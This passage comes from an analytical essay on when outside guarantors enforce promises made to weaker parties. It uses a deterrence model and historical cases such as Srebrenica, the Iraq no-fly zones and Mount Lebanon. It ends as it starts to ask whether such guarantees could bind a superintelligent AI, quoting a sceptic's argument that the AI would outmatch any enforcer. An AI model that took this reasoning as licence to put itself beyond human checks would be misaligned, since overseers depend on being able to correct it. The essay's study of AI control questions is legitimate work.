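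How fast a monitor has to be depends on how quickly a breach can do damage. The Upper Silesian procedure took months and still got some people their jobs back. In Estonia there was time to amend the law before it did much damage. Srebrenica fell in less than six days, and a request for air support had to pass through Tuzla and Sarajevo before it reached Zagreb. When a breach can do damage that quickly, the guarantor has to decide beforehand what it will do and who can give the order.

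After Srebrenica, Western governments threatened a much stronger response to further attacks and gave military commanders the authority to order it. On 28 August 1995 a mortar shell killed more than forty people near a market in Sarajevo. By the next day UN investigators had concluded that the Serbs fired it, and NATO began a bombing campaign the following night.

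## The cost of enforcement

The cost of enforcement can include money, lives, trade and the goodwill of other states. Suppose the neighbour has photographs of government soldiers burning the highland village. It could stop buying the government's oil, but its own refinery would have to close. It could send troops, but some of them would die. A letter of protest would require almost no sacrifice, but it would probably achieve almost nothing.

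### Two calculations

The five conditions come together in two calculations, one by the stronger party and one by the guarantor. The stronger party's calculation is the earlier inequality with *p* split in two. In this section *q* is the chance that the guarantor detects a breach, and *r* is the chance that it acts on what it has detected. *S* is the loss it then imposes, and *G* is still the stronger party's gain. The guarantee deters the breach if

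*q* × *r* × *S* ≥ *G*.

The numbers below are purely illustrative. In every row the breach is worth 10 to the stronger party.

| | *q* | *r* | *S* | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| Guarantor less likely to act | 0.8 | 0.3 | 30 | 7.2 | No |
| Worse monitoring | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 9 | No |
| Guarantor less likely to act, but with a heavier penalty | 0.8 | 0.3 | 45 | 10.8 | Yes |

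With the starting values of *q* and *S*, the promise fails once *r* drops below about 0.42. A weaker party with some power of its own can make up part of the shortfall. If the highlanders could inflict an expected loss of 3 by closing a road, the promise in the second row would just hold, at 10.2.

The guarantor's calculation determines *r*. Let *V* be what the settlement is worth to the guarantor, *t* the chance that acting restores it, *H* the reputation the guarantor would lose by doing nothing, and *C* the enforcement cost. The guarantor acts if

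*V* × *t* + *H* ≥ *C*.

If *V* is 20, *t* is 0.4 and *H* is 3, acting is worth 11 to the guarantor, so it will act at a cost of 10. If the government buys better artillery and *t* falls to 0.3, acting is worth only 9, and the guarantor will not act. The stronger party cannot see these figures exactly, so it has to estimate how likely the guarantor is to act.

The guarantor's interest affects *V*, and the balance of power affects *t*, *S* and *C*. Monitoring affects *q*, although a late report also lowers *t*. A weaker party with standing raises *q* by complaining, and can also impose a loss of its own. The last row of the table is probably too optimistic, because a heavier penalty usually harms the guarantor more as well. For example, a full trade embargo hurts both countries, so raising *S* this way may lower *r*.

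The model assumes that both sides weigh gains against losses, and that a loss of 10 cancels a gain of 10. A ruler who thinks a minority threatens the state's survival may put *G* far above any penalty a guarantor could impose. The model also treats detection and action as separate, but a guarantor that doesn't want to act may not look hard for violations. And it treats *C* as fixed, although the stronger party can raise it, for example by taking the guarantor's soldiers captive, as Serb forces did at Srebrenica.

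Another assumption is that the stronger party commits one breach of a fixed size. It can often divide the breach into smaller ones, an approach the economist Thomas Schelling called salami tactics. If each of ten small breaches puts a tenth of *V* and *H* at stake, acting against any one is worth 1.1 in the example above, while the cost of sending an army hardly changes. Azerbaijan took a village in Nagorno-Karabakh, then tolerated a blockade of the road, then built a checkpoint on it, and Russia did not consider any of these worth a confrontation. AI systems that were supposed to sanction one another would have to make the same calculation.

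### Leverage that works only once

A guarantor can punish bad faith simply by withholding something the stronger party wants, but once it has granted that thing, it has to take it away. *C* may therefore rise sharply on the day of the signing, even if *V* stays the same.

Romania's constitution of 1866 let only Christians apply for citizenship. At the Congress of Berlin, the great powers demanded equal rights for all faiths, and they recognised Romania in February 1880, after its officials announced that citizenship was open to Jews. But parliament had to pass a separate act for each Jewish applicant, and Krasner and Froats count only the 200 naturalisations mentioned earlier. Other counts are higher because they include nearly 900 Jewish veterans of the war of 1877, whom parliament naturalised as a group. Even by those counts, more than 99 per cent of Romania's Jews remained without citizenship.

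Krasner and Froats explain that if the powers had withdrawn recognition, they would have had no government to deal with when pursuing their other interests in the Balkans. Some of them had also used the leverage for other purposes. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, held back recognition partly to make Romania compensate German investors in its railways, and he largely lost interest in the Jews once it agreed.

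The European Union (EU) used the same kind of leverage more carefully when countries in central and eastern Europe applied to join. Judith Kelley's *Ethnic Politics in Europe* (2004) found that in Estonia, Latvia, Slovakia and Romania, persuasion alone rarely changed minority policy where domestic opposition was strong. Making EU membership conditional on a policy change usually worked, although the advice of bodies such as the High Commissioner on National Minorities often shaped the new law. Latvia, for example, had let its non-citizens apply for naturalisation only in stages, by age group, and the commissioner had objected for years. Parliament abolished the system in 1998, months after the EU had left Latvia out of the first group of ex-communist countries invited to negotiate, and voters upheld the change in a referendum.

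The great powers had accepted a declaration and a change of law from Romania. The EU made candidates wait for years and published regular reports on what they had done. But it too gave up its main leverage when eight of these countries joined in 2004 and two more in 2007.

Later research found less backsliding than this might suggest. Ulrich Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) found that in their first four years, the members that joined in 2004 complied with EU law better than nearly all the old ones. That is only indirect evidence about minorities, because the EU can take a member to court for breaking its laws, but few of those laws concern minority rights. *It Ain't Over When It's Over* (2009), by Guido Schwellnus, Lilla Balázs and Liudmila Mikalayeva, found little outright repeal of minority protections after accession. Latvia kept naturalisation open and since 2020 has given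 citizenship automatically to the newborn children of non-citizens. Slovakia, by contrast, introduced fines of up to €5,000 in 2009 for breaches of its state language law. This alarmed its Hungarian minority, and a later government softened the rules.

Terms can outlast the leverage that produced them, probably because laws acquire supporters and repealing them takes effort. A guarantor that expects trouble would still do better to keep some leverage that renews itself. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights only if every other member government first agrees that it committed a breach, so one friendly government can block the penalty. Withholding money is easier, and in December 2022 the member governments needed only a qualified majority to freeze about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary over concerns about corruption and the rule of law.

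### Northern and southern Iraq

From 1992 to 2003, American and British aircraft, with French help in the early years, patrolled northern and southern Iraq. The Kurds governed themselves under the protection of the northern patrols. But in the south, Saddam Hussein's government destroyed most of the society of the Marsh Arabs, Shia Muslims who lived in the wetlands where the Tigris and Euphrates meet.

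In the north the guarantors had begun with ground troops. *Crisis in Iraq*, a US Air Force history by Haulman, says that the international force grew to more than 20,000 within a month in the spring of 1991, and that the Iraqi army withdrew from a security zone of several thousand square miles. The ground troops left northern Iraq by mid-July, but by then the Kurds had territory and their own fighters, the peshmerga, to defend it. *Slippery Slope* (Knights, 2011) adds that the northern arrangement was also meant to deter ground incursions and artillery attacks. In October 1991 Iraqi forces pulled back behind a fortified line.

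The southern zone began in August 1992, more than a year after the army had crushed a Shia revolt there, and it banned only aircraft. Early reports suggested it helped a little. The Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP 1993) reported that Iraqi attacks on the marshes had since been limited to artillery shelling. But Human Rights Watch's *The Iraqi Government Assault on the Marsh Arabs* (2003) describes ground operations backed by helicopters over the next few years. The government also built dams and canals to keep the rivers out of the marshes, and satellite images showed that about 90 per cent of the wetlands were gone by 2000. Human Rights Watch estimates that about 250,000 Marsh Arabs lived in the area in 1991 and fewer than 40,000 in 2003.

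The guarantors almost certainly knew about this. A captured Iraqi document from 1989 set out plans to burn homes, cut off food supplies and move the villagers to dry land. Max van der Stoel, the UN's special rapporteur on Iraq, published it in February 1993. He asked every year for human-rights monitors in Iraq, and UN bodies endorsed the request, but the UN never sent any. More evidence would have raised *q*, but *r* was already close to zero for anything the Iraqi army did on the ground.

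Cost alone does not explain this. After Iraqi troops massed near Kuwait in October 1994, the Security Council forbade Iraq to strengthen its forces in the south. *Southern Iraq* (Jamieson, 2015) calls this a "no-drive zone" that kept out tanks and other heavy vehicles. The guarantors were therefore willing to restrict Iraqi ground forces in the same region when Kuwait was in danger. The Washington Institute's *U.S. No-Fly Zones in Iraq* notes that by 2001 the zones' stated military aims did not emphasise protecting Kurds or Shia.

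MERIP's *No-Fly Zones* (2001) puts the American cost of patrolling the southern zone at $1.4 billion in the year to September 2000, but the United States was already spending this to contain Iraq. Protecting the Marsh Arabs would have meant also attacking the Iraqi guns and troops on the ground, which would have cost more and risked drawing the United States into another war. Washington did not think protecting them was worth that.

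Protection in the north had limits too. In August 1996 one Kurdish faction invited the Iraqi army to help it take the city of Irbil from another, and Iraqi tanks entered the city. Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Jordan refused to let the United States strike back from their bases, according to Jamieson. President Clinton instead ordered cruise missile strikes on air defences in the south and moved the edge of the southern no-fly zone closer to Baghdad. This punished Saddam Hussein where it was easy to do so, but it did nothing for the Kurds who had fled Irbil. Even in ordinary times, Haulman reports, Turkey approved the northern operation for no more than six months at a time and allowed only forty-eight combat aircraft.

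The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ground troops because the two cases also differed in other ways. The Kurds had mountains and an experienced army, and Turkey, an American ally, wanted the refugees to go home. Many Marsh Arabs fled to Iran, which Washington had no wish to help. When the northern zone began, American forces still occupied about an eighth of Iraq. But the southern zone shows that a guarantor can spend heavily for years without making the relevant breach riskier for the stronger party.

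### Tripwire forces

A guarantor can try to make its promise more believable by ensuring that it would lose more by breaking it. One way is to station a tripwire force, a small contingent that could not stop an attack or slow it much, but that an attacker would have to fight. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what the 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought the United States could not stay out of the war after their deaths. The deaths raise *H*, the reputation the guarantor would lose by doing nothing. Walter gives the force Britain sent to Zimbabwe as an example of a tripwire force.

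*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that the effect is much weaker. Leaders can withdraw or choose not to retaliate even after their soldiers have died. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing peacekeepers in 1983, and from Mogadishu after losing soldiers in 1993. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 sailors, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation.

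Survey evidence is mixed on whether attacks on a guarantor's forces make its public more willing to fight. Americans disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat if they had read that twenty Americans were already dead. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) tested whether attacks on troops stationed abroad increase support for escalation, either to protect the country's reputation or for revenge. According to *The Truth About Tripwires*, the effects were small, limited to some situations, or absent. Ward and Musgrave report in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* that, in a survey about Korea, the expected costs and outcome of a war mattered more to Americans than the presence of troops. They acknowledge that soldiers' deaths might still affect real decisions in ways their survey missed, for instance by making it easier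 to get approval from Congress. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a doctoral dissertation, defends the older view that even a small force commits the guarantor, because an attack on it arouses nationalism at home.

A fast attacker may also win before help arrives. It can then dig in on the captured territory, which lowers *t* and raises *C*, perhaps by more than the deaths raised *H*. *The Truth About Tripwires* finds this reasoning in Soviet records on Korea. When the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, sought support for an invasion in March 1949, Joseph Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there might be as many as 20,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans put the number between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950 and told Kim that "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses."

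Besides the reduction in troops, the Communists had won in China, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Stalin was wrong about the result, because the United States joined the war within days and the South survived. But his questions suggest that he was trying to work out how much the troops could do, and that a few hundred did not worry him.

Berlin is harder to interpret. The archives contain no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, so *The Truth About Tripwires* concludes that the garrison had no attack to deter. But Fearon's selection argument suggests that the garrison may have been so effective that nobody bothered to plan one. The documents show Soviet and East German leaders worrying mainly about refugees and the East German economy, which gives some reason to doubt this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

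Larger samples support the idea that local military strength matters. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence worked better for American allies when more American forces were on their territory, and failed more often when those forces were only nearby. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett 1984) studied 54 attempts to deter an attack on another state. Deterrence tended to succeed when the defender had a favourable local military balance and close ties to the protected state, but success was not systematically associated with a formal alliance. Signorino and Tarar (2006) modelled the attacker's and defender's decisions together, using later versions of these data, and found that alliances did help. The studies therefore disagree more about the value of formal alliances than about the value of troops.

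### Deciding in advance

A guarantor can also make some of its decisions before a breach occurs. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed that fragile democracies sign contracts authorising groups of other democracies to intervene if, for example, a military coup overthrew the elected government. The contract would name the states that had to act and hold them accountable both before and after they did. Only violence could trigger it, because outsiders would find it too hard to judge a gradual slide towards authoritarian rule. An elected government could cancel the contract at any time, but coup leaders could not. Nine of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council could also void it, and no permanent member would have a veto.

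This would remove a legal obstacle and save time, but it would not compel anyone to act, and Buchanan and Keohane accept that guarantors might still break their word. It would also protect elected governments, which are often the stronger party in disputes with minorities. The 1960 treaty on Cyprus also authorised intervention in advance, and Turkey went far beyond what it allowed. The proposed review and the Security Council's power to cancel a contract are meant to prevent such abuse, though neither could easily remove an army that had already arrived.

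West Africa has had a similar arrangement since 1999, when the regional bloc ECOWAS adopted a protocol that allows it to intervene if someone overthrows an elected government. In January 2017 its troops entered the Gambia, a tiny country almost surrounded by Senegal, and the president, who had refused to accept his election defeat, left within days. After soldiers seized power in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS gave them a week to restore the elected president or face possible force. Niger is more than a hundred times the size of the Gambia, and the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on it as a declaration of war on themselves. ECOWAS did not attack when the deadline passed. The same rules applied in both cases, but enforcing them in Niger would have been far harder and more dangerous.

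A penalty can also be set to take effect unless someone stops it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let a participating government report a serious violation to the Security Council. UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Once a violation was reported, the guarantors could again impose a penalty by doing nothing, as the great powers could with Romania before 1880. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the sanctions' return as invalid, so even an automatic penalty depended on other states to apply it.

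The main objection to automatic commitments is that they remove judgement when a government may need it most. Schelling wrote that a believable threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, replies that leaders avoid such commitments for fear of being dragged into the wrong war. By Reiter's account, every alliance treaty since 1945 has wording that lets members stay out of a war, and even the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system did not let a computer start a nuclear war. Reiter's claim covers only decisions about war, where mistakes do the most harm. Governments may accept automatic rules more readily for sanctions or money, because they can lift sanctions or restore money if they were wrong.

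False reports of a breach also weaken deterrence. Let *f* be the chance that monitors report a breach when the stronger party has kept its word. A government that complies still expects to lose *f* × *r* × *S*, so it has reason to comply only if (*q* − *f*) × *r* × *S* is at least *G*. In the starting case from the table, an *f* of 0.2 reduces the result from 12 to 9, and the promise fails. Making the penalty automatic raises *r* to 1 and the result to 18, so the promise holds again. But a government that keeps its word now expects to lose 6, and may decide the agreement is not worth having. Anyone who wants a war can also try to fake a breach.

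The patrols over Iraq used a compromise. Knights describes rules that listed the offending acts, the targets pilots could hit in return and how hard they could hit them, but often left fairly junior officers to judge whether an act was on the list. It took twelve years to get the rules right. Even careful officers made fatal mistakes. In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing twenty-six people. The rules also protected people only against the listed acts. In 1993 an Iraqi Shia told *Time* that the allied jets had ignored the guns that were killing his people and attacked only the missiles that threatened the planes.

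## What the cases show when they are compared

Before they hand in their rifles, the highlanders might ask how often guarantors have kept promises like their neighbour's. Nobody seems to have counted every such guarantee, and doing so would be hard because the promises differ so much and many were never tested. But scholars have measured three related things: how civil wars end with and without a guarantee, how often allies fight when they promised to, and how much violence falls when peacekeepers arrive.

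### Civil wars with and without a guarantee

Walter studied forty-one civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. An outside power guaranteed a settlement in six of them, and all six settlements passed her five-year test. Of the other thirty-five wars, only two ended in a lasting settlement, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Both exceptions fit her theory, because peasant bands and hired tribesmen did most of the fighting. Neither side had its own army to disband, so settling did not leave it exposed.

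She rated the commitment weak in one of the six guarantees (Sudan, 1972), moderate in three (the Dominican Republic, 1965; Zimbabwe, 1979; Nicaragua, 1989) and strong in two (Lebanon, 1958 and 1976). She counted a promise without troops only if it was public. Vietnam is among the wars without a guarantee, although Richard Nixon privately assured South Vietnam's president that the United States would respond with full force if the North broke the Paris agreement of 1973.

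To check whether guarantors had simply chosen wars that were about to end anyway, Walter looked only at the seventeen wars in which the two sides negotiated seriously. All six with a guarantee settled, compared with two of the other eleven. The length of the war and the death toll had seemed to favour settlement across all forty-one wars, but they made no difference among these seventeen. Only a military stalemate still did. She also found that the two sides often agreed on the political terms and then got stuck on who would protect them while they disarmed. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements in Zimbabwe, called the Commonwealth troops at the rebels' assembly camps "really vital".

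This is good evidence that fighters wanted guarantees, but weaker evidence that guarantors did not pick the easy cases. Uganda's government and rebels signed an accord in December 1985 and asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for a peacekeeping force. Britain and Canada declined, and Walter treats the missing force as a reason the accord collapsed. But the rebels were winning, and they took the capital within six weeks. Britain and Canada may have stayed out because they expected the accord to fail.

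Six successes out of six is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If guarantees worked only 61 per cent of the time, six in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty. Two of Walter's coding decisions are open to question. She counts Chad in 1979 as a war without a guarantee, but three African states had promised a force to enforce the ceasefire. The force did not arrive on schedule and the government of national unity fell apart within months, so the case looks more like a guarantee that the guarantors did not fulfil. She counts Lebanon in 1976 as a success, but most historians date a single Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990, and by 1978 the Syrian guarantors were shelling Christian districts of Beirut.

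If both of these count as failed guarantees, five of seven guaranteed settlements lasted, compared with two of ten without a guarantee. The evidence still favours guarantees, but less strongly than Walter's own figures do. A gap this favourable to guarantees would appear by chance about one time in twenty, compared with about twice in a thousand for Walter's figures.

The five-year test is also generous, since Sudan's settlement passed it but collapsed after eleven years. By 1983 the government was trying to move southern soldiers north, which would have left the south without its own protection, and some of them mutinied. President Nimeiri, whose government had signed the agreement, then split the southern region into three and imposed Islamic law on the whole country. The war that followed lasted until 2005 and killed perhaps two million people. Oil discoveries in the south had given the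 government more to gain from breaking the agreement. Army officers had also overthrown the guarantor, Haile Selassie, in 1974, and the new Ethiopian government armed the southern rebels instead of defending the settlement.

In Zimbabwe, the settlement ended the war between the white government and the rebels, so it also counts as a success. But from 1983, Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, the main base of the other rebel movement that had signed. Britain's guarantee had covered only the transition, and Britain did not intervene. Walter's figures show that guarantees help to end wars, but not that they protect a weak group from whoever governs afterwards.

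### How often allies keep their word

Leeds found that states kept about 75 per cent of their alliance commitments, but her data stopped at 1944. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, extended the record to two hundred years and tried several definitions of reliability. They estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war and violated about a third. Reliability was lower after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members. A few closely related cases account for this drop, so it may not mean that allies in general have become less trustworthy.

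Figures of this kind may well understate the value of alliances. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, notes that by one recent count the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since the Second World War, although most of its alliances have survived. The usual method leaves out every attack that an alliance deterred, and it counts a commitment as fulfilled only if the ally enters the war. In 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan, and the American navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships towards them. No invasion followed, but because the United States did not go to war, its help would not count as fulfilling its commitment.

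The two-thirds figure is only a rough guide for guarantees of weaker parties. It is probably closer to an upper limit than an average, because a disarmed minority has less to offer a guarantor than an ally does, and an invasion is easier to recognise than a breach that happens one school or checkpoint at a time. Even that is uncertain, because some successes were not counted.

### What peacekeepers change

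Peacekeeping is closer to a guarantee than an alliance is, and researchers have done more to address selection bias in studying it. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti, in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), matched conflicts in which the UN intervened with similar conflicts in which it did not. They found that peace lasted longer when the UN arrived after the fighting had stopped, but found no effect on how soon a war ended when the UN arrived during it.

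Matching can only allow for differences that someone has measured. Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek tried to get around this limit in *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (2020). African countries take turns on the UN Security Council, and while a country is a member it can steer peacekeepers towards the wars it cares about. Whose turn it is has little to do with how dangerous a particular war is, so the extra peacekeepers are assigned somewhat as they would be in a random experiment. Fewer civilians died where they went. The method rests on the plausible but hard-to-prove assumption that a Council member influences the violence only through peacekeepers, and not, for example, through diplomacy or aid.

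The size of the force matters. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon, in *Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014), found that battlefield deaths in African civil wars fell as the UN sent more armed troops, but not as it sent more police or observers. Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Nygård (2019) used a statistical model to simulate different UN policies between 2001 and 2013, and estimated that large missions with strong mandates would have cut major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with no peacekeeping. This estimate is a projection from past patterns and assumes that the extra missions would have worked as well as the existing ones.

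Hanne Fjelde, Hultman and Desirée Nilsson compared places in Africa with and without peacekeepers in *Protection Through Presence* (2019). Rebels killed fewer civilians where peacekeepers were present, but peacekeepers struggled to stop killings by government forces, probably because a mission needs the government's consent to stay in the country. The average effect of peacekeeping is probably large, but smaller when the stronger party is the government that let the peacekeepers in.

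### Whether imposed protections fail

If Krasner and Froats are right, imposed protections should fail, and reciprocal or domestically supported ones should last. The minority treaties after the First World War are a good test, because a dozen governments accepted very similar terms within a few years.

By their account, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Baltic states kept most of their minority populations and brought them into civil society. Czechoslovakia and Hungary each had reasons to want the system to work. Minorities made up only about a tenth of Hungary's people, while millions of Hungarians lived across its new borders. Czechoslovak leaders hoped that fair treatment would make German nationalism less attractive to their German minority. Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia had large minorities at home and few of their own people abroad, and they objected to the system from the start. Poland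 kept its promise not to hold national elections on a Saturday, the Jewish Sabbath, but it closed Byelorussian schools and newspapers, and in 1934 it renounced its obligations altogether. When the Permanent Court ruled that Poland had wrongly evicted German settlers, it paid them compensation but did not return their land.

The pattern supports the thesis, but the countries with better records complicate it. In 1920 Hungary passed a law limiting the number of Jewish university students. Czechoslovakia never fully granted the self-government it had promised to its Carpathian region. Latvia's government closed many minority schools after a coup in 1934. Estonia went further than its pledge required, and from 1925 its German and Jewish minorities ran their own schools through elected councils. Estonia and Latvia had both given their pledges as a condition of joining the League, so how a ruler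 came to accept the terms seems to have mattered less than whether people with power in the country still wanted them ten years later.

Reciprocity has a mixed record as well. In 1955 West Germany and Denmark made parallel declarations about the minorities on either side of their border, which have worked well for seventy years. The Treaty of Lausanne of 1923 gave matching rights to the Greeks of Istanbul and the Muslims of western Thrace in Greece. A mob attacked the Greeks of Istanbul in 1955, Turkey expelled thousands of them in 1964, and the community shrank from about 100,000 to a few thousand. Greece took citizenship from tens of thousands of Muslims. Each government cited the other's breaches to excuse its own. As in Salzburg, the threat of reprisals did little to restrain a government that wanted to be rid of a minority.

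Some imposed protections have also lasted. Latvia kept its naturalisation law after joining the EU, and the Kurds of northern Iraq still govern themselves. Krasner and Froats could reply that these protections gained supporters inside the country, which is probably true. But that would mean imposing terms can create domestic support, so terms that lack it at the signing will not necessarily fail. The longest example comes from Mount Lebanon.

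### Mount Lebanon, 1861–1915

The powers and the sultan agreed on the new government in 1861, after a war between the Maronites, a Catholic community, and the Druze, whose faith grew out of Islam. The war had killed about 15,000 Christians and prompted the French landing. *The Long Peace* (Akarli, 1993) uses the Ottoman archives to reconstruct what followed.

The Ottoman government was the stronger party, and the people of the mountain were the weaker one. Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia were the guarantors, and Italy joined them in 1873. The terms, which the parties revised in 1864, provided for the Christian governor, a local police force, a limit on taxes and an elected council of twelve. Maronites were 57.5 per cent of the population but had only four of the council's seats, so they needed allies from other communities.

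The guarantors' *interest* had little to do with the welfare of the Lebanese. France saw the Maronites as its surest friends in a region it hoped to control, and Britain wanted to keep France out. When councillors tried to gain more power after 1908, the European powers supported the governor against them more firmly than the Ottoman government did. According to Ough's *Amid Rebellion, Invasion and Revolution*, France even refused a Lebanese Catholic as governor because he might be popular and useful to the sultan. But the rivalry lasted, which gave each power a strong reason to stay interested, whereas the guarantors of Kraków had settled their differences in a way that harmed the city.

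The *balance of power* was favourable because the mountain rises directly from the coast, so any European navy could land troops there, unlike in the Armenian provinces. France had already landed troops once, and Akarli shows that fear of another landing shaped Ottoman policy for decades. In 1866 the government ended a Maronite rebellion with as little fighting as possible, offered an amnesty and let the rebel leader leave on a French warship.

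The Lebanese gained *standing* through the council, which could veto any tax above the limit. When a governor needed more money in the 1870s, the council refused, and he had to cut salaries and the police force. Later governors raised revenue by giving the council control over new fees and the public works those fees funded. The council represented Mount Lebanon with an authority it had lacked in 1864 by 1912, when the powers and the Ottoman government agreed to strengthen it and to open two Lebanese ports to foreign ships.

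European consuls in Beirut did the *monitoring*, and they reacted quickly. In January 1876 the British consul objected to a decree that implied direct rule from Istanbul. Two days later, Ough reports, Istanbul told the governor that the decree was only for his information. The consuls were also partisan. The same year the French consul urged Maronites to arm against a supposed Druze attack, and the British consul and the governor had to calm the situation. With several rival consuls monitoring, it was harder for any one of them to invent a crisis.

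The *cost of enforcement* was low as long as a protest was enough. When it was not, the guarantor powers gave way on some of the lesser terms but kept the main ones in place. For example, Istanbul's high court violated the terms by extending its authority over the mountain's courts, and the powers protested repeatedly before accepting it.

Akarli and Ough both give much of the credit for the peace to the Ottoman government, which had its own reasons to want it. The way the arrangement ended suggests that the guarantee still mattered. In the autumn of 1914 the Ottomans entered the First World War against three of the guarantors, Britain, France and Russia, and alongside two others, Germany and Austria-Hungary. The Ottoman army occupied the mountain. The governor resigned in May 1915, and the government abolished the mountain's special status. Like Germany when it invaded Belgium, the Ottomans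 had little more to lose by breaking a promise to states they were already fighting. The war also gave them a new motive, because they feared an Allied landing on that coast.

Hunger and disease then killed about 200,000 people in Beirut and Mount Lebanon, including more than a third of Mount Lebanon's population. Country Studies blames a blockade of the coast by the Ottoman commander, Jamal Pasha. Others point to the Allied naval blockade and a plague of locusts, and *The Instrumental Role of the Famine of 1915-1918 in Nation-Building* describes responsibility as an open question. The borders of 1861 worsened the danger by leaving out the Biqa' valley, which supplied much of the mountain's food. Although the Lebanese had votes, courts and police, they depended on their neighbours for enough food to survive.

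After the war France, a former guarantor, returned as an occupier. In 1920 a majority of the council, seven members, declared for complete independence and set out for Damascus to make an agreement with the Arab government there. French troops arrested them on the road, a military court sentenced them to exile, and the French commander dissolved the council, which the Lebanese had built up under France's guarantee.

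### Ten cases side by side

The table shows how far each condition favoured the weaker party when someone tested the terms. For the cost of enforcement, "good" means the guarantor could bear it. Mount Lebanon appears twice because all five conditions changed when the war began.

| Case | Interest | Power | Standing | Monitoring | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków, 1846 | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Mixed | Failed |
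| Mount Lebanon, 1861–1914 | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Held |
| Mount Lebanon, 1915 | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Failed |
| Romania's Jews, from 1880 | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Good | Poor | Failed |
| Belgium, 1914 | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Failed |
| Åland, 1921–46 | Mixed | Poor | Good | Good | Untested | Held |
| Jews in Upper Silesia, 1933–37 | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good | Good | Held until it expired |
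| Northern Iraq, 1991–2003 | Good | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Mostly held |
| Mozambique, 1992–94 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good | Held |
| Srebrenica, 1995 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Failed |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2022–23 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Failed |

Northern Iraq is a looser fit than the others, because Saddam Hussein had promised the Kurds nothing that the patrols could enforce.

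No guarantee in the table held when the guarantor had little interest in it or lacked the means to enforce it, so both interest and means look necessary. Kraków is the clearest example, since Russia and Prussia could easily have stopped Austria if they had wanted to. Monitoring was good wherever a guarantee held, but it was also good in four of the six failures, so it probably helps mainly when the guarantor is already willing to act.

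A weaker party's own standing can partly replace outside power, as Walter's settlements suggested. The guarantees in Åland and Upper Silesia both held without foreign troops. But Germany occupied most of Belgium for four years, even though Belgium had its own government and army and a guarantor that cared what happened to it.

Two cases outside the table fit badly. The South Tyroleans eventually got most of what Italy had promised, although Austria could not coerce Italy, and Latvia kept its terms after the EU had given up its main leverage. In both countries the stronger party's politicians came to prefer the terms, or at least to dislike the alternatives. None of the five conditions measures this change directly. In the inequality it lowers *G*, the gain from a breach, and it may explain these outcomes as much as anything the guarantor does.

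Pairs of similar cases are more convincing than the table as a whole because they rule out many rival explanations, though never all of them. The Nazi government ruled both Upper Silesia and the rest of Germany from 1933 to 1937, but Jews kept their legal protection only in Upper Silesia, where the convention applied. The United States and Britain patrolled both northern and southern Iraq against the same ruler, but the Kurds in the north, who had their own army and territory, did much better than the Shia in the south.

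### What ten cases cannot settle

Five conditions with three ratings each allow 243 combinations, but the table has only eleven rows, so many other rules would fit it equally well. One such rule is that guarantees hold whenever the weaker party's standing is at least mixed and nobody invades from abroad.

Hindsight is a worse problem. If we rate enforcement as too burdensome just because the guarantor did nothing, the rating only restates the outcome. The ratings for Romania and Srebrenica rest partly on evidence from before the outcome, such as the great powers' other interests in the Balkans and the small force that the Security Council approved, but there is no such evidence for Åland.

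The cases are not independent either. Britain was a guarantor in four of the ten, and the great powers dealt with Romania and Mount Lebanon in the same years and with the same rivalries in mind. Nine of the ten come from Europe or its borderlands. Whether a case counts as a success can also depend on when it is judged. An observer in 1913 would have called Mount Lebanon a success after fifty-two years, and Sudan counts as one under Walter's test after five years.

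The choice of cases probably makes guarantees look worse than they are, because failures are written about more than successes. Massacres and invasions lead to inquiries, memoirs and long histories. The German and Danish minorities have gone to their own schools since 1955 without much trouble, and few people outside the region have written about them.

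## Whether the conditions carry over to superintelligent AI

In the ten cases just compared, the stronger party was always a government or an army, made up of people who needed food, money and allies. A sceptic can argue that such cases tell us nothing about a superintelligent AI:

1. A guarantee works only if somebody can impose a loss on the stronger party for breaking the terms.
2. A superintelligent AI would outmatch anyone who tried.
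3. So no guarantee could bind a superintelligent AI.

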